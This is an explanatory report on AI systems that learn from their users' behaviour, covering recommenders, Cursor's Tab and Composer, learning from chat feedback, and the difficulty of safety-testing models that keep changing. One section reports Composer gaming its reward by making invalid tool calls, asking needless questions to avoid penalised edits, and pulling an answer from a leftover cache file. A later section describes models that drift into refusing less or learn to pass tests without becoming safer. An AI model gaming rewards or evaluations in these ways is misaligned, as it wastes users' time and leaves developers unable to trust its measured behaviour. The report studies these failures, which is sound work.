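# When Using an AI System Also Trains It: How Users Adapt and What It Costs Them

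## What it means for use to be training

Many AI systems learn from the people who use them. A music service records which songs a listener plays to the end and which they skip, and uses that record to choose later songs. The maker of a coding assistant can count how often programmers accept the lines it suggests and train the next version on the result. The same action that gets the user a song or a line of code also gives the system an example to learn from.

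A person who notices that their use trains the system may begin to act with that training in mind. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) describes a listener on Spotify, the music streaming service, who likes a "guilty pleasure" song but skips it for fear that the algorithm will respond with too many others like it. The listener gives up a few minutes of enjoyable music in the hope of better recommendations over the following weeks.

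### Weights, feedback and reward

An AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, which determine its output for any given input. Training is the process of adjusting them. In the traditional scheme, as IBM's *What is continual learning?* describes it, developers assemble a large fixed dataset, pass it through the model in batches several times, and update the weights as they go. Then they test the model and release it. Deployment is the period after release, when the system serves real users, and in the traditional scheme this use does not alter the weights.

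An AI system can learn from use only if someone turns what users do into feedback. Explicit feedback is a signal that users give to rate or correct the system, such as a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is a signal that the developer takes from ordinary use, such as how long someone listened, whether they accepted a suggestion, or whether their next message sounded annoyed. Some training methods convert the feedback into a reward, which is a number assigned to each of the model's actions, and adjust the model to increase it. An accepted suggestion might get a positive number and a rejected one a negative number.

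What counts as ordinary use depends on what users know. In *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms*, Cen, Ilyas and Mądry (2023) imagine Facebook discovering that people ration their likes to steer their feeds. The company starts using the time each post spends on the screen instead, because people give off that signal without thinking. Once users find out, they scroll carefully too. Time spent on a post is implicit feedback when someone is just reading it, but it is much closer to a thumbs-up when they linger on purpose, and the company's log records the same number of seconds in both cases.

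### From frozen models to models that change within hours

Systems differ in how much they learn from use, and how soon. The large language models behind chatbots have mostly been slow to learn from it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes a linear process in which developers train the model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and deploy it. The model learns nothing from people while they are talking to it, but the developer may collect their feedback and use it to train a version for later release. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, puts the usual gap between releases at a few months. Use can therefore be training even here, but it trains a later version of the model, and each user's feedback is mixed with everybody else's, so users would have a hard time spotting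 the effect of their own.

A frozen model may also have a memory. The chatbot stores notes from earlier conversations and looks them up in later ones, so that it recalls a user's name or their dislike of long answers. The weights don't change, and the Oxford group insists that this is not the kind of learning it worries about. A developer can delete a stored note, but nobody yet knows how to remove an unwanted pattern from the weights reliably. The difference is hard for users to see, because either way they correct the system one day and it behaves differently the next. This report includes memory because it asks how people act when they expect their use to have later effects.

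Recommender systems, which choose songs, videos or products for people, go further by keeping a profile of each user that changes with every session. *Exclude from Your Taste Profile* (2023) describes Spotify's "taste profile" as the company's interpretation of a listener's taste, based on what they play and how they play it. Several systems hold parts of this profile, including recent listening, top tracks and artists, and a position on an abstract map of music. For years these systems treated everything a listener streamed as "representative" of their taste. The engineer who describes this problem worked on Spotify's recommendations and fell asleep to music every night, so sleep music made up more than 30 per cent of their listening. Their weekly playlist of new discoveries filled with drowsy piano music and rarely included the funk and West African music they played during the day.

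The engineer had not been trying to teach Spotify anything, but use trains the system whether or not the user means it to, and playing music to fall asleep can make its profile of the user's taste less accurate. Spotify's staff found that millions of people played music for similar purposes, and that these people used recommendations less than other listeners did. This difference is only suggestive, because people who play music to sleep or to quiet a child may want fewer recommendations anyway. Spotify has since given listeners ways to correct their profiles. In 2023 it let them exclude a playlist from the profile, and in March 2026 it announced an editor that would let paying subscribers view and reshape the profile, starting with a trial in New Zealand, according to The Next Web's *Spotify lets you edit your own algorithm with new Taste Profile feature* (2026).

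At the fast end, the model's weights change while people use the system. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes a recommender built at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, in which "the training does not stop" once the model goes into service. The system pairs each user action, such as a click or a like, with a description of the circumstances in which it happened, and uses the pair as a training example. A training machine processes these examples as they arrive and copies changed weights to the machines that serve users. Some of these weights are embeddings, rows of numbers that stand for particular users and videos, so the system's picture of each user is part of the model. Monolith copies the rows altered by recent activity at intervals of minutes. It copies the weights of the main network, which change more slowly, less often.

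Online learning means updating a system during deployment, using its ongoing interactions. In January 2026, the Oxford group judged that online learning at scale had not reached frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and thought it was some way off. Narrower products were already closer. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report using users' responses to produce new versions of a coding model as often as every five hours. The developers still test each version before releasing it, so they follow the usual sequence of training, testing and release, but can repeat it several times a day.

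For a user deciding whether to teach a system, how fast it learns may matter less than who benefits. A feed or a chatbot's memory is a personal learner, meaning that what it learns from a user mainly benefits that user. A coding model that serves every customer is a shared model, so what one programmer teaches it reaches all of them. Skipping a song to teach a feed makes sense because the listener expects better recommendations in return. A programmer who rejects a passable suggestion to improve a model with many users is doing something closer to charity. Systems can combine the two, as Monolith does with personal user embeddings and a shared main network.

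### Three claims that can come apart

The concern about these systems joins three claims:

1. Use and training have merged, so that what people do with a system changes how it later behaves.
2. People who know this act differently from how they otherwise would.
3. The change in how they act lowers the value they get from the system.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because one can be true while another is false. Engineering descriptions, such as the one of Monolith, can establish whether a system learns from use, but they don't cover what its users know or do about it.

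The literature describes two types of user. A naive user picks whatever is best now and ignores what the system will learn from that choice. A strategic user also weighs how their action will change the system's later behaviour. Neither term is a judgement of character. A naive user may understand the system well but not care to manage it, and a strategic user may be trying to help, like the TikTok user in Cen and colleagues' paper who likes a dull video because they want to see more from its creator.

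The same paper describes an Instagram user who comes across a cat video. They would enjoy it but believe that showing interest will bring them nothing but cat videos from then on. A naive user watches it. A strategic user who thinks Instagram measures viewing time stops the video early, while one who thinks it counts only likes and comments watches to the end without liking it. The two strategic users enjoy the video equally but behave differently because they have different theories of how the algorithm works.

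That dependence on theories is a problem for people who build recommenders, because they commonly rely on what researchers call the exogeneity assumption, which is that a user's reaction depends on the item shown and not on the algorithm that learns from the reaction. If it is true, a viewer who skips a YouTube video did not want it and would have skipped it whichever algorithm had recommended it. The assumption holds for naive users but fails for strategic ones, who react partly to influence what they are shown later. When a listener skips a guilty pleasure to avoid getting more songs like it, the song is recorded as one the listener dislikes. Reusing the data for a new algorithm is also risky, because behaviour that people adopted to suit the old algorithm may not predict well what they will do under the new one.

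Researchers disagree about how many users are strategic. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), a survey of research problems in the field, expects users "for the most part" to behave non-strategically. This is more a forecast than a finding, and part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of "strategic." The survey acknowledges that the value of picking an item can depend on the recommendations that follow, but it uses "strategic" for users who suspect the recommender of pushing content regardless of their interests and act to prevent it. The wider definition used here also includes a listener who trusts the recommender and skips a song to keep its suggestions suited to their taste.

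People's beliefs about a system may also differ from what it does. In the model that Cen and colleagues use, a strategic user's behaviour depends only on how the user believes the platform chooses, even if that belief is wrong. In the music-player study built on that model, songs were chosen at random, but participants still behaved differently depending on what the researchers had told them. So people can put effort into teaching a system that is learning nothing from them.

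The claim about value is the hardest to establish, although it is the easiest to assume. Value to the user means the benefit of present use plus the benefit of later use. Skipping the song lowers the present benefit to raise the later one, and the total can be higher as a result. In an example from the 2023 paper by Cen and colleagues, a film service sorts all viewers into three types: those who click on horror, those who click on comedy, and those who click on anything. One viewer likes mostly horror, along with a few films that the service classes as comedy. If this viewer clicks on everything they like, the service classes them as someone who will watch anything and gives them a feed that is half comedy. If they skip the few comedies, it classes them as a horror fan and shows them almost nothing but horror. Skipping the comedies therefore gets the viewer a better feed and the service more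 clicks.

The example is simplified, and its viewer knows exactly how the service works, but it shows where a loss would have to come from. Someone who correctly foresees the consequences of their choices can still act naively, so by their own long-run reckoning they should do no worse for having looked ahead. They can lose if they guess wrongly about the system, and other people can lose if the behaviour trains a model they share. The viewer gains compared with acting naively, but does worse than they would with a service that could recognise a horror fan who likes certain comedies, since that service would have given them both the good feed and the comedies. Whether teaching a system leaves users worse off therefore depends on whether the comparison is with a naive user of the same system or with a better system.

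### Teaching and privacy

People also hold back from systems to keep things private, rather than to influence later recommendations. The two motives can produce identical logs. When Cen and colleagues surveyed their participants, several mentioned private browsing, the browser mode in which they are not signed in to their accounts. One used it to check things without upsetting their "preferences", and another used it for embarrassing searches. In both cases the service still receives the search, but has no signed-in account to attach it to.

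Even the embarrassed participant had a mixed motive, since the reason they gave was that they expected related advertisements afterwards. Two imaginary cases help separate the wish to protect recommendations from the wish for secrecy. If the service kept a full record of the search but never changed its behaviour because of it, a person protecting their recommendations would stop using private browsing, while a person who wanted secrecy would continue. If the service learned from the search but no human could ever see the record, the first person would still use private browsing, and the second might feel less need to.

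The motives call for different remedies. Cen and colleagues, whose 2023 paper is about designing systems that people need not outwit, mention that a platform's willingness to protect privacy also influences trust, but they leave this out of their formal account of why users look ahead. Spotify's exclusion button lets users keep a playlist's plays from affecting their recommendations, which is what the sleeping engineer wanted. But the excluded plays can still appear in some parts of the app, including the list of recently played music, so the button does little for someone who shares a phone and wants to keep their listening private. Strict limits on who may see the listening record would help that person but would not keep the piano music out of the engineer's recommendations.

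## How deployed systems learn from their users

Cursor, a company whose code editor suggests and writes code for programmers, has published two unusually detailed accounts of how its models learn from use. One covers Tab, which proposes the programmer's next edit, and the other covers Composer, which carries out whole tasks. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026 and later renamed the editor Grok Build, as Constantin reports in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (2026), but both accounts call it Cursor.

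### Tab: learning when to keep quiet

Cursor's Tab model predicts what a programmer will do next whenever they type a character or move the cursor. If the prediction looks good enough, the editor displays it, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. The model handles more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a large record of what programmers accept and reject.

Cursor wanted to show fewer bad suggestions, which distract people from their work. A more capable model solves only part of this problem, because sometimes nothing in the code indicates what the programmer will do next, and it is better to suggest nothing. In 2022, GitHub Copilot, a rival assistant, handled this with a small separate model that scored each situation using 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. Copilot showed nothing if the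 score was below 15 per cent. Cursor instead retrained Tab, the model that makes its suggestions.

It used reinforcement learning. The model varies its behaviour at random, the developer records the reward that each action earns, and an algorithm makes well-rewarded actions more likely and badly rewarded ones less so. Jackson and colleagues illustrate Tab's reward with simple numbers: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

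0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25 per cent, so a model that maximises the reward will show suggestions above that threshold and hide the rest. Nobody has to program the threshold separately. Tab's real reward also takes account of the size of a suggestion and of jumps to other places in the code.

The training method needs fresh data, for a mathematical reason. To improve the model, the algorithm has to know which way to change the weights so that the average reward goes up. The policy gradient theorem gives that direction:

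direction of improvement = average of [reward × direction that makes the suggestion more likely]

The average covers the suggestions the current model makes, each counted as often as the model makes it. When the model's weights change, those frequencies change too, and the old log describes the behaviour of a model no longer in use. If the new version starts proposing whole functions, for example, the log may contain hardly any reactions to them. Cursor therefore has to release each new version and observe how users respond before updating the model again. Releasing a version and collecting the data takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

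The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If conditions were otherwise equal, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer to ignore.

### What a kind user teaches

The reward counts an acceptance as evidence that a suggestion was useful, but users may accept suggestions for other reasons. Suppose, for example, that a certain kind of suggestion is useful 20 per cent of the time. If programmers accept only the useful ones, the expected reward for showing one is 0.20 − 0.25 = −0.05, and the model learns to hide them. If some programmers also accept near misses to encourage the tool, knowing they will have to fix or delete them, acceptance might rise to 30 per cent. The expected reward would then be +0.05, and the model would learn to show these suggestions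 even though they are still useful only 20 per cent of the time.

Users don't have to accept many useless suggestions to do this. Accepting one in eight brings the rate to 30 per cent, and anything above one in sixteen crosses the threshold. Strict users can cause the opposite problem. If a suggestion is useful 30 per cent of the time, but programmers reject more than a sixth of the useful ones to hold the tool to a higher standard, the model stops offering it.

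Fresh data would not correct either mistake, because the users who encouraged the old version would also encourage the new one. In the mathematics, the reward depends only on the state of the code and the suggestion, which is another form of the exogeneity assumption. Since Tab is a shared model, the mistakes would make it worse for everyone who uses it, including programmers who accepted only the suggestions they wanted. Cursor's post does not report whether any users encourage the model in this way.

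### Composer: a new version every five hours

A programmer describes a task to Composer, which reads files, edits code and runs commands until it has finished. Most of its training takes place without users. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in simulated sessions that closely imitate the real editor, with rewards for correct, concise and well-made code. Jackson and colleagues point out that the computer on which Composer runs its commands is much easier to simulate than the programmer who directs it, so they added a training loop in which Composer learns from real programmers.

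Each cycle starts in the editor, where software turns the user's actions into signals. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the fragments of text that a language model reads and writes) from sessions with the current version and condenses them into rewards. It then calculates how to adjust all of the model's weights and produces a new version. The team tests this version on several benchmarks, including CursorBench, a set of tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. If it is not noticeably worse at anything, the team releases it to users and the next cycle can begin. The process takes about five hours.

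Speed matters here for the same reason as with Tab. It also matters because the signal from users is noisy, so the algorithm needs large batches of data to make progress. If much of that data came from older versions, training would be more likely to keep strengthening a behaviour past the point where it helped anyone.

Cursor measured the effect in an A/B test, which compares versions given to different users at the same time. After this training, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent a dissatisfied follow-up 3.13 per cent less often, and delays fell by 10.3 per cent. The post gives no margins of error, and the first two gains are small. The figure for surviving edits is the most informative, because a programmer who accepts a poor edit to be encouraging will probably have to remove it later. The fall in complaints is harder to interpret, because users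 also complain less when they have given up on getting a better answer.

### How Composer gamed its reward

A model trained on a reward tends to exploit gaps between the reward and what its developers wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it happened at least twice in Composer's loop.

The first case involved tool calls, the instructions Composer uses to open a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. When Composer was likely to fail a task, it could therefore avoid a bad score by making an invalid call. Training reinforced this habit until Cursor began to include invalid calls as negative examples.

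The other case was harder to spot because the behaviour is often a good one. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and code it never wrote could not be penalised, so Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Programmers do want questions when a request is ambiguous, but nothing in this reward made it better to stop asking and start editing. The rate of editing would have fallen steeply, but Cursor noticed the trend through its monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the rate.

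In both cases Composer had learned to take a score of zero rather than risk a negative one. Tab has the same option by design, but it does no harm there because a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing. When someone asks Composer for an edit and gets a needless question instead, they lose time.

Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of gaming is harder to get away with among real users. People with work to do will object to a model that cheats, whereas in a simulation it just earns a higher score. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a model that scores higher on it is a better model. Their argument depends largely on that condition. A programmer's objection helps only if the system records it as one, and by Cursor's account, it was the company's monitoring that revealed the excess of questions. Automated monitoring can also catch cheating in simulations.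 Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how it caught a later version that, when asked to rebuild a deleted feature in a simulated task, recovered part of the answer from a leftover cache file.

Cursor expects the feedback loop to change as Composer takes on longer jobs. At the time of the post, most users responded within an hour of an edit. If a model works alone for several hours, users will respond less often, but they will be judging a finished piece of work each time. The company is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. A firm's programmers would have more reason to correct a model that only their firm uses, since they would get much more of the benefit.

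### Learning from conversations

Chatbot users seldom give a signal as clear as pressing an accept button, but their replies can contain feedback. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used another model to classify users' messages in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. About 27 per cent of the messages retried an earlier request with feedback, such as a correction or an added detail. Only 1.25 per cent expressed praise or satisfaction. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83 per cent of users' messages gave corrective feedback.

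The team, most of them at Meta, built two training methods on this material and called the approach reinforcement learning from human interaction. In the first method, when a user complains about an answer, the model rewrites the answer in response, and training then makes the rewrite more likely and the original less likely. The second method is for requests that drew no feedback. A model summarises the user's past conversations into a "persona", which might record that they like statistics and dislike long introductions. The model being trained writes 64 answers to a request, a separate reward model scores them using that persona, and training favours the highest-scoring answer over the lowest-scoring one.

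The researchers started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, and had an AI judge compare its answers with ChatGPT's original ones. The untrained model won 32.5 per cent of the comparisons, and the version trained on rewrites won 52.0 per cent. In a control condition, the model answered again without seeing either the complaint or its first attempt, and training on those new answers raised its win rate to 46.3 per cent. The users' comments therefore account for only a little under 6 of the 19.5 points gained. Personas also added little on AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of following instructions, where the persona method scored 77.9 per cent against 77.0 for a version that ignored personas. They made more difference when the judge assessed how well answers suited the particular user.

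The feedback also needed heavy filtering. Training on rewrites improved the score in the comparison with ChatGPT by 23.4 points with filtering, but by only 2.5 without it. The raw conversations included harmful suggestions and feedback that contradicted the user's earlier request. Courtesy can also distort what users write.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to learn from a user's next message without a reward model or a rewritten answer. In one of their examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only yes or no. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they had asked for yes or no only. The researchers then show the same model the question together with the complaint, and calculate how likely it would now be to produce each token of its first answer. The training signal for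 a token is

log (probability with the complaint in view ÷ probability without it)

If the probability of the word "water" dropped from 0.6 to 0.1, the signal would be about −1.8, and training would make the word less likely in similar situations. If the complaint made no difference to a token's probability, the signal would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that token. When the next message is unrelated to the answer (in one case the user asks for an email and then for the product of two numbers), the signal stays close to zero throughout the answer. The technique is called self-distillation because the model acts as its own teacher, with only the user's reply as extra information.

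The gains were uneven. The researchers trained several small open models on 14,000 conversations that others had selected because they contained feedback. On AlpacaEval 2.0, Qwen3-8B rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent and the smaller Qwen3-4B from 37.9 to 46.1, but Qwen3-4B fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on a set of hard mathematics and coding problems. When trained on randomly drawn conversations instead, Qwen3-8B still improved to 50.7 on AlpacaEval but lost 0.6 points on the hard problems.

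Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested whether the method could adapt a model to an individual user, with another model playing the user. After 50 exchanges with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original model in more than 85 per cent of comparisons, and after 200 exchanges in more than 95 per cent. When the simulated user began to prefer the opposite style, the model adapted to that too. A real person whose replies had this much influence would have good reason to choose them carefully.

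Teaching by conversation can take the user little extra effort. Someone who corrects an answer usually wants the corrected version, so the same message helps them now and trains the model for later. The programmer who accepts a bad suggestion to encourage Tab gets no immediate benefit. But a person who could fix the answer themselves, or who already has what they need, has to write an extra message to teach the model. Jin and colleagues predict that people will give more feedback once they know that models learn from it. Their experiments could not test this because they used logs of past conversations. Kleine Buening and colleagues also used such logs for their general training.

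### What laboratories had deployed by late 2026

Wilf-Townsend noted in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (December 2025) that no AI laboratory had released a general-purpose model that could update itself through everyday use. He mentioned Tab's several updates a day as one way companies were working around this limitation.

In January 2026, the Oxford group forecast that such learning at scale was still some way off, and that forecast still held in early December. No large laboratory appears to have announced a general-purpose model whose weights change while it serves the public. Developers were still training new models before releasing them, and in November, EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026) described SpaceX's next model following that order. One obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network overwrites earlier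 learning when it learns something new. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that good memory systems could achieve most of the same results without changing the weights.

Developers were nevertheless training large models on large amounts of usage data. Cursor and SpaceX's AI arm jointly developed Grok 4.5, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) dates to July. Cursor reports that the model's training data included trillions of tokens from its editor, covering how programmers work and how they interact with AI agents. A programmer's session in the editor could therefore help train a later model with a different name.

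Composer remains the closest to an exception among language models of any size. In December 2026, Cursor's *Composer* page offered version 2.5 and still linked to the description of the five-hour loop, but this does not prove that the loop was still running under the new owner. Composer 2.5 was also trained with a method closely related to self-distillation. Cursor's engineers inserted short hints where the model had gone wrong and trained it towards what it would have done with the hint. The hints came from Cursor rather than from users' replies.

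### Testing a model that keeps changing

When a government institute tests a frozen model for dangerous abilities, its report describes the same model that people will use, at least until the next release. If the model learns from its users, the report goes out of date as people use the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users for six months. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it for legitimate reasons, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users argue with its refusals, and most of them are honest developers in a hurry, so the model learns that giving way tends to please people. By the end, it refuses less than it did during testing, even though no one has attacked it.

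Some users might deliberately attack a system that learns from them. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method cannot distinguish harmless lessons from hostile ones, and that people could use repeated conversations to steer a model towards unsafe behaviour. New lessons alter the same weights that hold the model's safety training. Continuous testing may not solve this, according to the Oxford group, because a model that also learns from the tests may learn to pass them without becoming any safer.

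Cursor's loop avoids the worst of this by freezing each version long enough to test it. But the company runs those tests itself, and they are meant to catch drops in performance. An outside evaluator could not keep up with a new version every five hours. At that rate, a month-long safety study would cover only the first of about 140 versions.

Version numbers lose some of their meaning for the same reason. A label such as "GPT-4-0613" refers to one fixed set of weights, so researchers can repeat an experiment on it and investigators can tell which model a person was using when something went wrong. "Composer 1.5" covered a series of models a few hours apart. A company that retests and releases in steps can at least number and store each model, but when weights change continuously, no natural point separates one version from the next.

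Deciding which models to regulate raises a similar difficulty. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply some rules only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, a rough measure of a model's capability. Wilf-Townsend argues that this measure will become less reliable if models gain abilities from use. If each user's copy learns separately, there could be as many models to regulate as there are users.

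He illustrates the problem of liability with an insurance agent. A developer takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race, and another company adapts the model for the insurance business. Over time, the agent using the adapted version trains it, without meaning to, to discriminate illegally against clients. The agent caused the change but had little chance of detecting it, while the developer understands the model best but no longer controls what it learns. Regulators can currently concentrate on the laboratories because those with the expertise usually also have control, but this could change if models learn from use.

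Responsibility for what a system learns is hardest to assign when it learns from one person. When a model learns from many users, as Composer does, no single user determines what it learns, and the developer decides which actions count as feedback, what reward each one earns and whether to release the new version. The case for holding the developer responsible is therefore fairly strong, even when the model learned the behavior from users.

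Both Wilf-Townsend and the Oxford group expect pressure for closer supervision after release. The Oxford proposals include a limit on how far a model may drift from its tested state before it needs retesting, a detailed log of what it has learned from use, and a design that keeps safety behaviour in a part of the model that use cannot alter. The group concedes that none of these is fully developed. Wilf-Townsend adds that monitoring each user's copy of a model would raise privacy problems, because a record of what the model has learned from someone would also show what that person did with it.

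## Theory: why users who look ahead act differently

Users who know that a system learns from them have more reason to act differently the more their present actions change what comes later, and the longer they expect to keep using the system. Researchers have formalised this trade-off by comparing a rule of behaviour for naive users with one for strategic users.

### The naive and strategic policies

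Cen and colleagues used the simplest version of the theory to design their music-player experiment. In it, a platform shows a user one item at a time, for T steps. Z stands for an item, such as a song, and B for what the user does with it, such as listening for 50 seconds and pressing "like". U(B, Z) is the immediate benefit the user gets from responding to Z with B. A policy is a rule that gives a response to every item the platform might show.

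The naive policy looks only at the current item:

naive response to Z = the B that makes U(B, Z) largest

Nothing about the platform appears in this rule, which is the exogeneity assumption in symbols. The strategic policy looks at all the steps together:

strategic policy = the policy with the largest expected value of U(B₁, Z₁) + U(B₂, Z₂) + … + U(B_T, Z_T)

The small numbers mark the steps. The user chooses every B and has some influence over every Z after the first, because the platform picks each new item based on earlier items and responses. Cen and colleagues write A for the algorithm that turns this history into the next item. A strategic user imagines following each policy against A for all T steps, adds up the benefits, and chooses the policy with the highest total. The total is an expected value, or average, because chance may affect both the items and the responses.

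When T = 1, for example when a user is about to delete an app, the two policies are the same. The sum has only one term, and the platform picks Z₁ before the user acts, so the user has no later recommendations to influence and simply chooses the best response to Z₁.

A is the algorithm as the user believes it to be. The real algorithm is not in the formula, so a false belief can change behaviour as much as a true one.

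Strategic behaviour need not involve a sacrifice. If a listener enjoys a song equally whether they press "like" or "dislike" afterwards, the naive rule favours neither button, and a strategic user can press whichever will bring better songs. Strategic behaviour involves a sacrifice when the platform learns from something the user wants for its own sake, such as listening. The earlier model by Cen and colleagues (2023) can also include a penalty for the effort of departing from naive behaviour.

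The two versions treat time differently. In the 2023 model, users care about the recommendations they will get once the platform's picture of them has settled, so waiting a month to use their data would not make them naive. The 2024 model has a fixed number of steps, and its users choose a policy once, at the start, without revising their beliefs about the algorithm. They also value each item separately, so the model cannot represent someone who enjoys one cat video but is tired of them by the tenth.

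### A cat video, with numbers

In this invented example, an app offers someone a cat video worth 1 to them, and will show them ten more items afterwards. If they watch it, the app fills their feed with cat videos, which are worth only 0.3 each once there are so many. If they skip it, the app shows them a mixture worth 0.5 an item. For comparison, the table also includes an app that treats the video as skipped even if they watch it, and an app with a fixed feed worth 0.4 an item.

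| What happens | Benefit now | Ten later items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| User watches, app learns | 1 | 10 × 0.3 = 3 | 4 |
| User skips, app learns | 0 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 5 |
| User watches, app ignores it | 1 | 10 × 0.5 = 5 | 6 |
| User watches, feed never learns | 1 | 10 × 0.4 = 4 | 5 |

On the app that learns, a naive user watches the video and gets 4, while a strategic user skips it and gets 5. The strategic user would get 6 if they could watch the video without affecting their feed. They do no better than they would with the fixed feed, because they give up a video worth 1 to improve their later items by a total of 1. The naive user would do better with the fixed feed.

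A user who wrongly believes that the fixed feed learns, and so skips the video, gets 0 + 4 = 4. The naive user gets the same total from the app that does learn, so in this example overlooking real learning hurts the user as much as imagining learning that isn't there.

Whether to skip the video also depends on how many items come after it. Skipping improves each later item by 0.2, so it takes more than five later items to make up for missing the video. With ten items to come, someone unsure whether the app learns from views should skip only if they think the chance that it does is above one half.

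*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) derives a threshold of this kind for people who spend time on things they don't much value. In the model, a user decides deliberately whether to open an item, but impulse determines how long they stay, and the algorithm is designed to maximise that time. Suppose enough other users like a tempting item that the feed offers it by default. A user who accepts it keeps getting more of the same, worth a each time, while one who refuses gets nothing that time but from then on gets the item they prefer, worth b.

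If the user values each step at γ times the one before, where γ is below 1, refusing pays when γb is greater than a. Shirali expresses this as a distance the user must look ahead:

1 ÷ (1 − γ) > b ÷ (b − a)

If the tempting item is worth 0.8 and the preferred one 1, the user has to look more than five steps ahead to turn the tempting item down. If the tempting item is worth 0.95, the user has to look more than 20 steps ahead, because each better recommendation adds so little. Users who don't look far enough ahead accept the tempting item every time, which is also what the algorithm's owner would want. A button for signalling disinterest would help even if pressing it took a little effort. If the tempting item holds attention twice as long as the preferred one and pressing the button takes 0.1 worth of effort, the threshold drops from 5 steps to 3.5.

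### One user among many

The app in the cat-video example is a personal learner, so the user who skips the video gets all the benefit. With a shared model, the benefit is spread across all users. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026), which models how writers and language models influence each other's style, represents this difference with a number, ρ. When ρ = 1, each writer's copy of the model learns only from that writer. When ρ = 0, every copy receives the same update, based on the whole population. Values in between mix the two kinds of update.

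Suppose that 1,000 people with the same tastes as the cat-video user share one feed. Its later items are worth 0.3 each if everybody watches the video and 0.5 each if everybody skips it, and the value rises evenly with the number of people who skip. One person's skip now improves each later item by only 0.0002, so over ten items that person gains 0.002 but gives up the 1 they would get from watching. Everybody therefore watches the video and gets 4, although they would all get 5 if they all skipped it. A single skip would still benefit the group, because the 1,000 people would gain a total of 2 from it, more than the 1 that the skipper gives up.

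Users also have less incentive to mislead a system when each of them has little influence on it. *Privacy and Mechanism Design* (Pai and Roth, 2013) surveys work that connects this incentive to differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that one person's data can hardly affect a result. In this version, replacing one person's report changes anyone's expected benefit by a factor of at most about 1 + ε, where ε is a small number. If benefits run from 0 to 1, nobody can gain more than 2ε by giving a false report, which is 0.002 when ε = 0.001. For 100 people acting together, the limit on what each can gain rises to 0.2. But the same guarantee makes any report, even a random one, nearly as good for the user as the truth. A self-interested user therefore has little reason either to deceive such a system or to teach it carefully.

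One user can have a large influence even when there are many users. In an example from the survey, a planner asks a crowd whether they prefer the beach or the mountains, then sends everyone to the place that fewer people prefer. People get 10 if everyone goes to their favourite place and 5 if everyone goes to the other. If mountain lovers outnumber beach lovers by one, any one of them can reverse the decision, and double their own payoff, by claiming to prefer the beach. Cursor's Tab also has a threshold, the acceptance rate above which it shows a suggestion, but it has so many users that one programmer would rarely change whether a suggestion is shown.

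One person can have much more influence when a model learns from a small group, such as the programmers at one firm. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies training in which a few people compare a model's outputs and an algorithm tries to serve their average interest. It proves that, in the worst case, one strategic rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, the rater pretends to care strongly about a feature that nobody cares about, which pulls the model towards what the rater does care about.

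With k raters, any method that never rewards false reports can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average benefit. The proof relies on a classic voting theorem that any rule nobody can gain by manipulating must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. The paper's own method allows a small incentive to lie but achieves much better results, under extra assumptions about the data and the available choices.

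People may also teach for reasons other than their own benefit. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided it, to influence what other people saw. The paper suggests that one user acting alone is unlikely to change recommendations on a large scale, but shows mathematically that an organised group can, as when members of a majority promote items that a minority likes. The calculation for the shared cat feed leaves out such motives. Someone who valued other people's enjoyment as much as their own would skip the video, giving up 1 so that the group could gain 2.

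### Lying to an agent that does what it is told

Users have reason to manage their clicks partly because a system may misread them. In *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent*, Kolumbus and Nisan (2021) found that users can often gain by giving false information even to a system that cannot misread them. In the situation they studied, each user tells an automated agent what they want, and the agent learns through repeated play how to get it. Advertisers who let software bid for them are in roughly this position.

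In one of their games, two firms sell the same product, and each firm's agent repeatedly chooses how much to produce. If the agents choose quantities q₁ and q₂, the market price is 1 − q₁ − q₂. Each unit costs a firm 1/2 to make, but its agent knows only the cost the firm reports. The agents use learning methods that, over time, do about as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight. In this game, such methods lead to a predictable long-run average.

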